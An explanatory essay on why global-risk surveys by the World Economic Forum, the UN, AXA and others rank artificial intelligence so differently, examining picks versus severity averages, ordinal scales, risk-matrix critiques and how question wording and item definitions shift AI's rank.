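# Why Expert Panels on Global Risk Rank Transformative AI the Way They Do

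## What global-risk surveys ask and where they place AI

A global-risk survey asks a large group of people about dangers to the whole world. The organiser draws up a fixed list of risks, such as war, pandemics, debt crises and extreme weather, and turns people's answers into a ranking. Most respondents are executives, officials, academics or members of civil society groups. Organisers tend to call them experts, and each may be an expert on one or two of the risks, but nobody is an expert on them all. Each entry on the list, with its name and definition, is called an item, and all the main lists now have an item for artificial intelligence.

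That item's rank varies widely. In the best-known survey, it ranks near the bottom for the next two years and near the top for the next ten. A panel made up mostly of an insurer's staff ranked it first in October 2026. In a 2025 Delphi study, AI specialists gave several AI risks a greater than one-in-ten chance of leading to catastrophe, as the study defined it, within five years. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's.

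The survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) gets the most attention. The report is the 21st in a yearly series from the Geneva organisation, which brings political and business leaders together at Davos. The Forum writes the report for decision-makers who have to weigh present crises against longer-term priorities. The United Nations (2024) started its own survey in 2024, arguing that perceptions help institutions and governments set their priorities, whatever technical risk assessments may show. The French insurer AXA has run a third survey with the polling company Ipsos for over a decade. A low ranking can matter because issues that draw less attention often lose funding too, as a UN News story republished as allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) points out.

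### The Global Risks Perception Survey

The World Economic Forum bases its risk rankings on its Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS). It defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. For the 2026 edition, it surveyed respondents on 33 risks between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after removing those that had no substantive answer, took less than two minutes or looked like duplicates.

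Three questions produce the rankings. Respondents pick the one item they think most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026, and the World Economic Forum counts the picks. They then rate how severe each of the 33 items is likely to be, from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Severity means the impact on people, the economy or environmental resources worldwide, and an item's severity score is the simple average of its ratings. The survey has no separate question about how probable each item is. By the Forum's count, 1,105 of the 1,302 respondents rated the severity of at least one item for at least one period. The rest of the questionnaire covers how one risk might set off another, which remedies are most promising, and how calm or stormy respondents expect the world to be.

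AI's rank differs widely across three measures. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 8th among candidates for the crisis of 2026, with 4% of the picks. Only roughly fifty people chose it, but that was enough to bring it into the top ten, which it had missed the year before. Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of trade and finance as weapons, leads with 18%. By severity over two years, AI ranks 30th, with only three items below it, while inflation is 21st and infectious diseases are 27th. By severity over ten years, AI ranks 5th, behind extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical change to Earth systems, and misinformation and disinformation.

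The same people, in the same sitting, ranked AI 8th for the coming year, 30th for the next two years and 5th for the next ten. A danger that simply grows with time would not produce that sequence, so some of the difference must come from the change of question between the first ranking and the other two.

The item was also close to 30th over two years and 6th over ten in the 2024 and 2025 editions. Its near-term rank barely moved across these editions, even though AI systems improved enormously over the same period. The World Economic Forum counts AI among the items whose severity scores rise most between the two-year and ten-year outlooks. Respondents are fairly relaxed about technology in general over the short run. When asked about the technological outlook as a category, 32% expected the next two years to be calm or stable, and 18% expected the same of the next ten.

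### The UN and AXA rankings

The UN's method is closer to a conventional risk assessment because it separates likelihood from severity. Between February and May 2024, respondents rated 28 risks on two scales from 1 to 7: how likely each was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, and how severe the impact would be if it did. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. The scores range from 23.4 to 37.2, which is consistent with multiplying the two ratings, for a maximum possible score of 49. After cleaning the data, the UN had 1,111 responses from 136 countries.

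"Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies" came 17th of the 28, with a score of 31.0. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2. AI's rank is a weak guide to the level of concern because scores in the middle of the list were close together. Large-scale war, in 10th place, scored only 1.6 points more than AI.

AI looked more pressing on other questions in the same survey. The United Nations asked when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a large part of humanity, and 42% of those who answered put the AI item one to seven years away, the largest share for any item in that window. Respondents rated multilateral institutions' readiness to deal with AI at 4.1 out of 7, slightly below the average of 4.3 for all risks. The UN therefore listed AI among 11 "global vulnerabilities", its term for risks that people consider both important and poorly prepared for.

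The second UN report came out on 15 September 2026, with answers from 1,300 people in 155 countries. United Nations staff write that concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power they make possible, "rose sharply". In 2024, the AI item reached the regional top ten only in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia. By 2026, allAfrica reports, AI-related risks had also entered the top ten in Europe and North America. The item ranked 24th of 28 on preparedness, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). It ranked 21st in 2024.

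Press coverage of this report shows that "top risk" can mean different things. UN News reported that large-scale war topped the experts' fears. EcoAvant's *Riesgos globales ONU 2026* (2026), a Spanish account of the same survey, reported that the biggest risk was the failure to act on climate change, not war or AI. The data support either headline. Climate inaction ranked first for importance. War made the biggest jump, 16 places, and Xinhua specifies that the jump was in imminence, meaning how soon people expect the harm.

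Respondents to AXA's survey choose their top five from a list of 25 risks, based on potential impact over the next five to ten years. A first choice earns five points, a second choice four, and so on. For AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), Ipsos questioned 3,595 experts, most of them the insurer's own employees, and 23,000 members of the public between 14 May and 19 June 2025. The experts ranked "Artificial intelligence and big data" 4th, behind climate change, geopolitical instability and cybersecurity. It ranked 2nd among experts in Africa, 3rd in the Americas and in the combined Asia Pacific and Middle East region, and 5th in Europe, which supplied nearly half the panel. It had also ranked 4th overall in 2023 and 2024, according to AXA (2024).

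AI and big data jumped to first place among experts in Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026*, published on 15 October 2026. They ranked ahead of climate change, and it was their first time at the top in the report's 13 editions. Of the experts who put AI among their top risks, 54% said it was emerging rapidly and only 9% thought public authorities were well prepared for it. The public still ranked climate change first, with AI now second.

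| AI item's place | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, severity over two years | 29th | 31st | 30th |
| World Economic Forum, severity over ten years | 6th | 6th | 5th |
| AXA, experts | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| AXA, general public | 10th | 7th | 2nd |

AI made a similar leap in the German insurer Allianz's survey of business risks. The January 2026 Risk Barometer ranked it second, up from 10th a year earlier, with 32% of respondents choosing it (Allianz, 2026). But the survey covers risks to firms, and a firm can have good reason to fear a failed AI project that would hardly register as a global risk.

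Fieldwork dates matter when comparing these results. The Forum conducted the survey for its 2026 edition in August and September 2025, so the nearest counterpart is AXA's 2025 edition, conducted in May and June of that year. AXA's horizon of five to ten years is also close to the longer of the Forum's two. These two surveys agree rather well, with AI ranked 4th of 25 risks by AXA's experts and 5th of 33 by the Forum's. The panels were different and so were the methods, since AXA's experts chose five worries while the Forum's rated all 33 risks. AI's first place in AXA's 2026 edition comes from a later survey and is no evidence that the two panels disagree.

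The UN's 2024 question about likelihood and severity looked ahead to 2050, further than either of the others, and AI ranked 17th. In the Forum's ten-year ranking, published the month before the UN began its fieldwork, AI ranked 6th. A longer period evidently does not raise AI's rank by itself. The UN surveyed different people, asked them to consider likelihood as well as severity, and combined AI with other frontier technologies in one item. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

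### What none of the lists names

Much of the argument about catastrophic AI risk is about transformative AI, which none of these organisations put on its list. Transformative AI is AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The definition depends only on the size of the effect, so it covers AI of any design or level of intelligence, and good outcomes as well as bad ones. Someone who fears transformative AI may worry that it will replace most human work within a few years, that people will lose control of it, or that a government or company will gain overwhelming power by owning the best machines.

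The Forum's item covers the adverse outcomes of "AI technologies", with no minimum scale beyond the one that applies to every global risk. The UN's definition mentions generative AI and gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples of harm. AXA pairs AI with big data. All three surveys list related risks separately. The Forum has items for cyber insecurity, misinformation, other frontier technologies, and the concentration of strategic resources and technologies. The UN has one for power concentration driven by technology, which ranked 19th in 2024, two places below AI. AXA's 25 risks include "disruptive technologies", "smart and autonomous systems", ethical risks in the use of technology, and the future of work.

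Respondents to the GRPS can nominate a risk they think is missing, but the ranking includes only the 33 listed risks. One respondent may therefore rate the AI item with the loss of human control in mind, while another is thinking of a biased hiring program. The Forum averages their ratings, so the result does not directly measure the panel's opinion of transformative AI.

### Why AI might stand where it does

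The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks 30th over the two-year horizon because respondents see its risks as still relatively distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict or misinformation. This is an inference, since respondents don't give reasons for their severity ratings. The low rank reflects a belief about AI if respondents think its dangers are distant, but it results from how the Forum divided up its list if they count those dangers under other risks. In that case, some of the worry about AI contributes to misinformation's 2nd place over the same two years. Either way, the rank also depends on how the survey words the AI item.

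The scale may matter too. A risk can rank high in a count of single picks even if only a minority finds it alarming, but to rank high in an average of ratings from 1 to 7, it needs most people to find it serious. That could be why AI comes 8th by one method and 30th by another. The choice of panel may also matter, since the specialists in the Delphi study differed widely from the generalists who fill most of these surveys. But specialists have biases of their own and may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

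The time horizon, meaning the period a question covers, affects the rankings, since the Forum's respondents rank AI 25 places higher over ten years than over two. It is less clear whether they expect the harm to come later or are just more willing to imagine bad things further off. Recent events may also affect the rankings. Pandemics were the top concern of AXA's experts in 2020 but had dropped out of their top ten by 2025, and in the UN's 2026 survey biorisks and new pandemics lost more perceived importance than any other risk. If people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, AI could rank low over two years because no AI disaster has yet been large enough to remember.

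Alternatively, the respondents could be right that global-scale harm from AI is unlikely before 2028 and much more likely by 2036. The UN's 2024 figures are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the window of one to seven years that 42% chose for AI overlaps both of the Forum's horizons. The Forum's two-year period runs into 2028, so it is too early to tell whether the respondents are right.

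## What a rank measures: picks, severity scales and averages

A person who ranks one risk above another may be comparing any of four quantities. Probability is the chance that an event happens within a given period. Conditional severity is the harm the event would do if it happened. Expected loss is probability multiplied by conditional severity, so a 1% chance of an event that would kill 100 million people has the same expected loss as a certain event that kills one million. Order of concern is the order in which someone wants the risks dealt with. It can reasonably differ from expected loss, for instance when an official puts a smaller danger first because their own agency can do something about it.

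A risk can rank high on impact and low on likelihood. In the World Economic Forum's survey for 2017, respondents gave weapons of mass destruction the highest impact of any risk on the list and the second-lowest likelihood, above only unmanageable inflation, according to *The Global Risk Report 2017*, a summary on the website Climate Diplomacy. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is improbable but would be enormous could rank it high or low, depending on which quantity the organiser asks for.

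The United Nations (2024) asked its panel to rate likelihood and severity separately. The severity ratings were conditional on the risks occurring, since respondents rated how bad the impacts would be "if they were to occur by 2050". They also ranked the five risks that most needed action from multilateral institutions.

### One question for two quantities

The GRPS has no such separation. Respondents rate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, a phrase with two natural readings. One respondent may suppose that AI goes badly wrong by 2028 and estimate how bad that would be. Another may estimate how much harm AI will do by 2028, allowing for the good chance that nothing much happens. Someone who thinks that losing control of AI would be ruinous, but gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance by 2028, should answer 7 on the first reading and perhaps 1 or 2 on the second. The Forum averages both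 kinds of answer.

A good number of respondents seem to mark a risk down when they think it improbable, even though the words "if it occurs" in the World Economic Forum's definition of a global risk might encourage them to assume that it happens. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards 28th by severity over two years, 16 places below online harms, and 20th over ten years. A panel asked to imagine both things happening would probably not put them in that order, and the 2017 panel, which rated likelihood separately, put weapons of mass destruction first for impact. The comparison with 2017 is rough, because the panels differ and the 2026 item includes hazards as well as weapons.

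The AI item's average score rises from 3.50 for the two-year horizon to 5.28 for the ten-year horizon, but this doesn't show whether respondents allowed for probability. They may have scored the longer horizon higher because it leaves more time for something to go wrong, or they may have ignored probability and expected AI to be capable of more damage in 2036 than in 2028.

### How the Forum stopped asking about likelihood

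The World Economic Forum used to ask about likelihood and impact separately. For its *Global Risks Report 2017*, respondents rated the likelihood of 30 risks over ten years from 1 to 7. The Forum attached a probability to every number, from below 5% for a 1 to above 95% for a 7, so that respondents would interpret the scale the same way. They rated impact as minimal, minor, moderate, severe or catastrophic. These five labels replaced an abstract scale from 1 to 7, which the Forum called "subject to interpretation and thus bias". Respondents could also choose "no opinion", and the Forum discarded any answer that covered only one of the two questions.

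Even this version was of little use for very unlikely catastrophes, because a respondent who gave an event a 4% chance and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance would both have ticked 1.

The World Economic Forum's next edition, *Global Risks 2018* (2018), shortened the likelihood scale to 1 to 5, from very unlikely to very likely. The two questions remained until the 2021 edition, whose respondents rated the severity of a risk's impact "if it were to occur", according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, *WEF Report Identifies Environmental Degradation, Climate Change Among Top Risks*. That wording was much less ambiguous than the present question.

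The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) dropped both scales. Respondents chose nine risks from a list of 37 and ranked them by potential damage over the next ten years. First place earned nine points, second place eight, and so on. Another question asked when each risk would become a critical threat, but none asked how likely it was. The Forum explained that ranking would let people answer "with more confidence" than a scale from 1 to 5, but it gave no reason in its technical notes for dropping likelihood.

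The ranking exercise lasted one year. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) introduced the present severity scale to gather "more granular perceptions of risk", but did not restore the likelihood rating. Only the two ends of the severity scale have labels, so it is much the same kind of abstract seven-point scale that the Forum had given up six years earlier as open to bias.

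### The UN's importance score

The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2024) defines a risk's importance score as its likelihood rating multiplied by its severity rating. This resembles an expected loss, but the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they give an order without fixing the distances between ratings. A likelihood of 6 is higher than a likelihood of 3 but not necessarily twice as high, so the product may not track the real loss.

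A score that multiplies likelihood by severity can differ widely from expected loss. On the UN's severity scale, 1 means "no impact at all" and 7 means an extremely severe impact. A risk that is extremely likely but would have no impact therefore scores 7 × 1 = 7, although its expected loss is zero. A risk that is extremely unlikely but would have an extremely severe impact gets the same score, 1 × 7 = 7.

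No risk on the actual list comes near those corners. The square roots of the lowest and highest scores give typical ratings of about 4.8 and 6.1, so all 28 risks are within roughly one and a quarter steps of each other on a seven-point scale. AI and large-scale war are seven places apart in the ranking, but their typical ratings differ by a seventh of a step.

### Picks reward a minority, averages dilute it

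The GRPS ranks AI 8th by single picks for 2026 and 30th by average severity over two years. A count of picks records only each person's first choice. Roughly fifty people chose AI, and the other 96% of the panel could not vote against it. The count would be the same whether those others considered AI a close second or were completely indifferent to it.

With 33 items to choose from, an item can reach the top ten with few picks. Sixteen items drew 1% of the picks or less. Seven more drew 2%, or about 26 people each, and ranked 11th to 17th. If half the people who picked AI had chosen something else, AI would have ranked among those seven.

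An average, by contrast, counts everyone who rates the item. Of those who rated AI's severity over two years, 54% gave it 3 or less and 9% gave it 6 or 7, so the low ratings outweigh the high ones. Online harms show the opposite pattern. Less than 1% of respondents picked them as the world's most pressing danger, which places them 32nd, but enough people rated them fairly serious to place them 12th by average severity over two years.

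The counting method can't explain all of AI's 22-place gap, because the two questions also differ in substance. For the pick, respondents choose the risk most likely to present "a material crisis on a global scale" in one year, regardless of how far it would exceed that threshold. For the severity question, they rate the amount of harm over two years. A respondent could therefore pick AI as the most likely crisis of 2026 and rate its severity at 4 without contradiction.

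The rules for picking have changed as well. *Extreme Weather Tops this Year's List of Global Risks* (2024), a chart by the data-graphics site Voronoi, records that respondents could choose up to five risks for the 2024 edition. They now choose one. A risk that many people rank third or fourth loses their votes under the new rule, so risks can enter or leave the top ten between those editions without anybody changing their mind.

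### What an average leaves out

Averaging severity scores has another weakness. In an invented example, ten people rate two risks from 1 to 7. All ten give risk A a 4. Nine give risk B a 3, and the tenth gives it a 7. A's average is 4.0 and B's is 3.4, so A ranks higher even though one person gave B the highest possible score.

That result depends on counting the step from 6 to 7 as no bigger than the step from 3 to 4. If each step up the scale instead means ten times as much harm, a 3 stands for 1,000 units, a 4 for 10,000 and a 7 for 10 million. A's average harm is then 10,000 units, and B's is about one million, or 100 times as much.

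| Meaning of one step up the scale | Average harm, risk A | Average harm, risk B |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of harm | 4 | 3.4 |
| Twice the harm | 16 | 20 |
| Ten times the harm | 10,000 | 1,000,900 |

The tenfold step is an assumption, because the GRPS does not define its steps. Different respondents may well have different steps in mind. But B overtakes A even with much smaller steps, as soon as each one means about 1.7 times the harm of the one before. A scale that covers both labour shortages and nuclear weapons probably needs larger steps than that.

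Organisers shouldn't necessarily convert every score into harm and average the results. In the tenfold case, one person's answer supplies more than 99.9% of B's total. If that person knows something the others don't, the simple average of 3.4 hides it. If they misread the question or exaggerated, the harm average of one million is useless. To find out which it is, an organiser has to ask for the reasons behind the 7. At the least, they should publish the spread of answers beside the average.

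The Forum publishes the spread of ratings for AI. On the tenfold assumption, more than 95% of the harm implied by the two-year ratings would come from the 9% of respondents who answered 6 or 7. If the Forum averaged harm instead of ratings, AI's rank would depend almost entirely on these respondents, who barely affect it now. AI would not necessarily climb from 30th, because items with higher average ratings usually have more 6s and 7s too.

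### The case against scoring, and the defence

Risk analysts have argued about such scores for years, mostly when discussing risk matrices, which companies, hospitals and governments use widely. A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. The central critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), examined their mathematical properties and found four kinds of fault.

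A typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. This is partly due to range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. Matrices can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Their categories don't contain the information needed to allocate money well. Nobody can objectively assign one severity category to an event whose consequences are uncertain, so two users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

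Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for risks whose frequency falls as their severity rises, leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and the two add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is high on one scale and low on the other, so it is rated a medium risk. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is low on both, so it is rated a low risk. Yet the expected loss is 0.09 for the "medium" hazard and 0.14 for the "low" one. In this example, every low hazard has a higher expected loss than every medium one.

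Many lists of global risks fit this pattern, combining common troubles that do limited damage with rare ones that could do a great deal. The UN's product and the Forum's old pair of scales closely resemble the matrix. The current GRPS score does not, because it has a single scale, but it still suffers from range compression and ambiguous inputs. Respondents also have to weigh likelihood against severity in their heads, so nobody can check how they did it.

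Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested how often the reversal happens in practice, using Canadian estimates for 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.81, so the conditions for Cox's problem were present. They gave each severity category ten times the weight of the one below, the same assumption as in the example of A and B. Range compression was clear, with a thousandfold spread among the risks in the "low" category. But the matrix sorted the real infections into low and medium correctly, and they found wrong orderings only after adding invented cases to fill a gap in the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

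*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems, including doing arithmetic with ordinal scores, and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. That is sound advice where there are records of past events. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the probabilities would also have to come from people's judgement, though an explicit 2% is easier to challenge than a score of 3 out of 7.

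Defenders of rankings reply that critics hold them to a standard they were never meant to meet. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) concedes that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but he values them because they focus decision-makers on the highest priorities and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating itself. The World Economic Forum similarly says in the preface to its 2026 report that the report aims to focus leaders on emerging challenges and "does not offer predictions".

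This is a fair defence of running the surveys, but it limits what anyone can do with the results. If a rank is only meant to direct attention, AI's 30th place can't be cited as evidence that the danger over two years is small. The Forum doesn't always keep to this modest reading. In the same preface, it calls geoeconomic confrontation "the most severe risk over the next two years", which sounds like an estimate of harm. Directing attention towards some risks also directs it away from others, so the defence works only if the order is roughly right.

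### Why a rank can move when the score has not

A risk's rank depends on the other risks' scores as well as its own, so it can rise even when the panel is no more worried about that risk. If three risks score 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4, and the leader drops to 3.3 the next year, the runner-up takes first place with the same 3.5.

Small differences in score can also produce large moves in rank. In the Forum's ten-year ranking, AI is 5th with 5.28 and geoeconomic confrontation is 19th with 4.57, a gap of 0.71 points over 14 places, or about 0.05 per place. Geoeconomic confrontation falls from 1st over two years to 19th over ten, though its score falls only somewhat. The vast majority of the other risks score higher over ten years than over two, so it would probably have lost places even if its own score had held steady.

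The Forum reports changes in both rank and score for environmental risks. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, most of these risks fell in the two-year ranking and all of them fell in score, so they were not merely overtaken by other risks. Scores are also needed to interpret a rank that stays the same. AI has stayed around 30th in the two-year ranking for three editions, which could mean that the panel's concern hasn't changed, or equally that AI's score rose along with the scores of the risks ranked near it.

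## How the wording of the AI item affects its place

Respondents may have had different things in mind when they rated AI, depending on the definition they read and whether they had already counted the same harm under another item. Even a full set of scores wouldn't show these differences.

The World Economic Forum defines "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities". The definition includes generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and covers consequences for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies.

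Almost any harm from AI fits this definition, from a chatbot's bad medical advice to human extinction. But respondents get little help in imagining the harms. Most of the Forum's 33 definitions list examples. The one for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards mentions sabotage of laboratories and power plants, and the one for extreme weather mentions wildfires, floods and heatwaves. The AI definition's only example is generative AI, which is a technology rather than a harm.

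The Forum takes a broader view in its own chapter on AI, which discusses mass unemployment, a loss of purpose and military crises that escalate in seconds. It describes loss of control to AI systems as "the ultimate threat to societies". Respondents answered the survey months before that chapter came out.

### AI harms that fit other items

Many of these harms also fit elsewhere on the list. The ranks below are from the 2026 edition.

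| Harm that AI could cause | Item that also covers it | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated news and videos | Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Autonomous weapons used in war | State-based armed conflict | 5th | 12th |
| Automated hacking | Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |
| Jobs lost to machines | Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 13th | 14th |
| Mass surveillance | Censorship and surveillance | 14th | 15th |
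| A few owners controlling the best AI | Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | 15th | 11th |
| An engineered pathogen | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th |

None of these seven definitions mentions AI, though the definition of unemployment mentions automation. All seven items rank above AI over two years, but only misinformation ranks above it over ten years.

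The Forum suggests that, because of this overlap, respondents may count AI's near-term risks as part of armed conflict or misinformation. If they do, the AI item covers only harms that fit nowhere else, mainly loss of control. Someone who thinks loss of control is impossible by 2028 but plausible by 2036 would then rate AI low over two years and high over ten, as the panel did.

It is unclear how many respondents reason this way. In a separate question, the Forum gave each of them ten random risks and asked which other risks each was likely to trigger. Misinformation and cyber insecurity are among the risks that respondents linked most closely to AI. A person who regards misinformation as a consequence of AI could reasonably include it when rating AI, and the published question has no instruction on whether to do so.

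The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) shows how much AI's apparent importance can depend on the label. Respondents chose the coming year's likely crises from a separate list of 20 risks, which had no general AI item but did include "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation". That item came 2nd, chosen by 53% of respondents. The same panel ranked the general AI item 29th for severity over two years, near the bottom of that list. The prefix "AI-generated" may have done little to raise the misinformation item's rank, since plain misinformation came 1st for severity over the same period.

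### How AI got its own item

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2017* gave AI, geo-engineering and synthetic biology as examples in a single item on the adverse consequences of technological advances. The Forum also reported answers to special questions about 12 emerging technologies in that year's survey. Respondents most often named AI and robotics as a technology that would worsen global risks, and more than 40% put it among the three most in need of better governance. The panel was evidently more worried about AI than about most other new technologies, but the main ranking could not show this because AI had no item of its own.

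By the 2023 edition, the item was called "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies". The World Economic Forum gave six examples: AI, brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geo-engineering, quantum computing and the metaverse. In its full ranking, the item came last of 32 risks over a two-year horizon and 18th over a ten-year horizon.

The Forum then split the item in two. In the 2024 edition, AI ranked 29th of 34 over two years and 6th over ten, while the remaining frontier technologies ranked last and 24th.

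News about AI could explain its much higher place over ten years as easily as the split could. Respondents to the 2023 edition finished answering on 5 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents to the 2024 edition answered a year later, when AI was constantly in the news. The answers from 2017 suggest that the old item hid some concern about AI, though they don't show how much. The other 2024 surveys hint at the same thing. AI came 17th in the UN's, whose item includes other frontier technologies, and 4th among AXA's experts, whose item adds only big data.

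The clearest evidence that wording affects rank comes from an item about crime. "Illicit economic activity" ranked 31st over ten years in the 2024 edition of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*. In the *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), the Forum moved cybercrime into the item and renamed it "Crime and illicit economic activity (incl. cyber)", and it rose to 15th. For the 2026 edition, the Forum dropped the bracket and listed cybercrime under cyber insecurity again, and the crime item fell to 29th. Different people answered each year, and the 2025 edition had only 909 respondents, but it is hard to believe that the panel became far more worried about smuggling and tax evasion for a single year.

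### Unpacking an event makes it seem likelier

Psychologists have a theory of why descriptions matter so much. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event behind it. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

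P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Two descriptions of the same event can have different support. Naming the event's parts, called unpacking, usually increases its support because people don't think of every part unprompted.

In an invented example, "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "AI causes no catastrophe" has a support of 98, so the judged probability of a catastrophe is 2%. A second questionnaire names three routes to catastrophe: engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and loss of control. If each has a support of 1.5, the total is 4.5 and the judged probability rises to 4.5 / 102.5, or about 4.4%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

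Tversky and Koehler tested the idea by asking Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. The students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The figure for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when those causes were also judged separately. More than nine in ten American deaths were in fact natural, so unpacking raised both an estimate that was too low and one that was already too high.

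Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing untypical examples of a category can also make people judge it less probable than if it were only named.

Support theory concerns probabilities, while GRPS respondents rate severity. But many of them seem to take probability into account when they do, so the same effect could well influence their scores. That would put the AI item at a disadvantage, because most of the other risks come with examples and it doesn't. The item's mention of generative AI may even lower its score by making people think of chatbots. A list of examples that included autonomous weapons and loss of control would probably raise it.

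### The number of categories pulls answers towards equal shares

In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related effect, which they called partition dependence. The probabilities people assign depend on how many categories an organiser divides the possibilities into. Fox and Clemen argued that people start by giving each category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject better, but even specialists in decision analysis showed it.

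The best-known example, which Fox and Clemen discuss, is an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978. They asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw six named causes, such as battery trouble, and a category for all other problems, to which they gave a probability of 7.8%. Another group saw only three of the named causes and the same category. Based on the first group's estimates, the second group should have given "all other problems" 46.8%, because it now included the three missing causes. They gave it 14% and assigned most of the missing causes' probability to the causes still listed.

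The GRPS question about the coming year's crisis works in a similar way, since respondents choose one item out of 33. An equal share would be 3%, and AI got 4%. The list has nine economic items and one for AI, so someone who started from equal shares would give economic risks 27% before thinking about any of them. Respondents clearly adjust from equal shares, because geoeconomic confrontation got 18% and several items got almost nothing. But the 4% that put AI in 8th place is so close to an equal share that it is weak evidence of how worried the panel was.

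This bias affects severity scores less because they don't have to add up to a fixed total. A respondent can give all 33 items a 7.

### How merging or splitting would change AI's rank

When respondents pick only one risk, merging or splitting items mostly adds or divides their shares. If the Forum merged AI, which got 4%, with misinformation, which got 7%, and everyone stuck to their choice, the new item would have 11% and rank 3rd. Adding cyber insecurity's 3% would bring it level with armed conflict in 2nd place. If the Forum split AI into two equally popular items, each would have 2% and rank 10th at best. The figures for the mergers are upper limits, because the car experiment suggests that a merged item attracts less than its parts do in total when listed separately.

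With averages, by contrast, respondents can rate one item highly without lowering another's score. In principle, a merged item should score at least as high as its most harmful part, because the whole can't do less harm than that part. An item combining AI and frontier technologies would then keep AI's 5th place in the ten-year ranking.

Respondents may instead score the merged item halfway between its two parts, which would lower its place. Frontier technologies rank 25th over ten years, so they can't score above geoeconomic confrontation, which is 19th with 4.57. AI scores 5.28, so the merged item would score at most about 4.93. At the average spacing of 0.05 points per place, that means roughly 12th place, or lower if frontier technologies score well below 4.57. The combined item's 18th place in the 2023 edition looks more like the result of averaging, although opinions about AI have changed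 since.

Splitting the AI item would have less predictable results. People who most fear loss of human control would give an item on it a 7. But a sceptic who now gives AI a 5 because of job losses might give loss of control a 2, so the new item could easily score below the present one. Any extra AI items that scored well would also push other risks down the ranking.

### Wording tests on AI risk

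In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and randomly assigned them different wordings of a question. Every version concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", where disempowerment means that people lose power over their own future for good.

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
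|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than AI-caused extinction overall. Yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for extinction caused by AI in general. One would expect this if naming a mechanism gives people more reasons to take an outcome seriously. The doubling somewhat exaggerates the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers and 5% and 10% are neighbouring choices. The means differ by only about a fifth.

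The same survey found a larger effect on timing. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. The 69-year difference is remarkable because occupations consist of tasks. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that these answers are of little use as forecasts, but they still show how strongly a question's wording can influence experts.

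Members of the public can be far more sensitive to the form of a question. The team behind the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 exercise in which specialists and people with strong forecasting records estimated and debated catastrophic risks, asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2% when the team asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 30 million when it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of very rare events.

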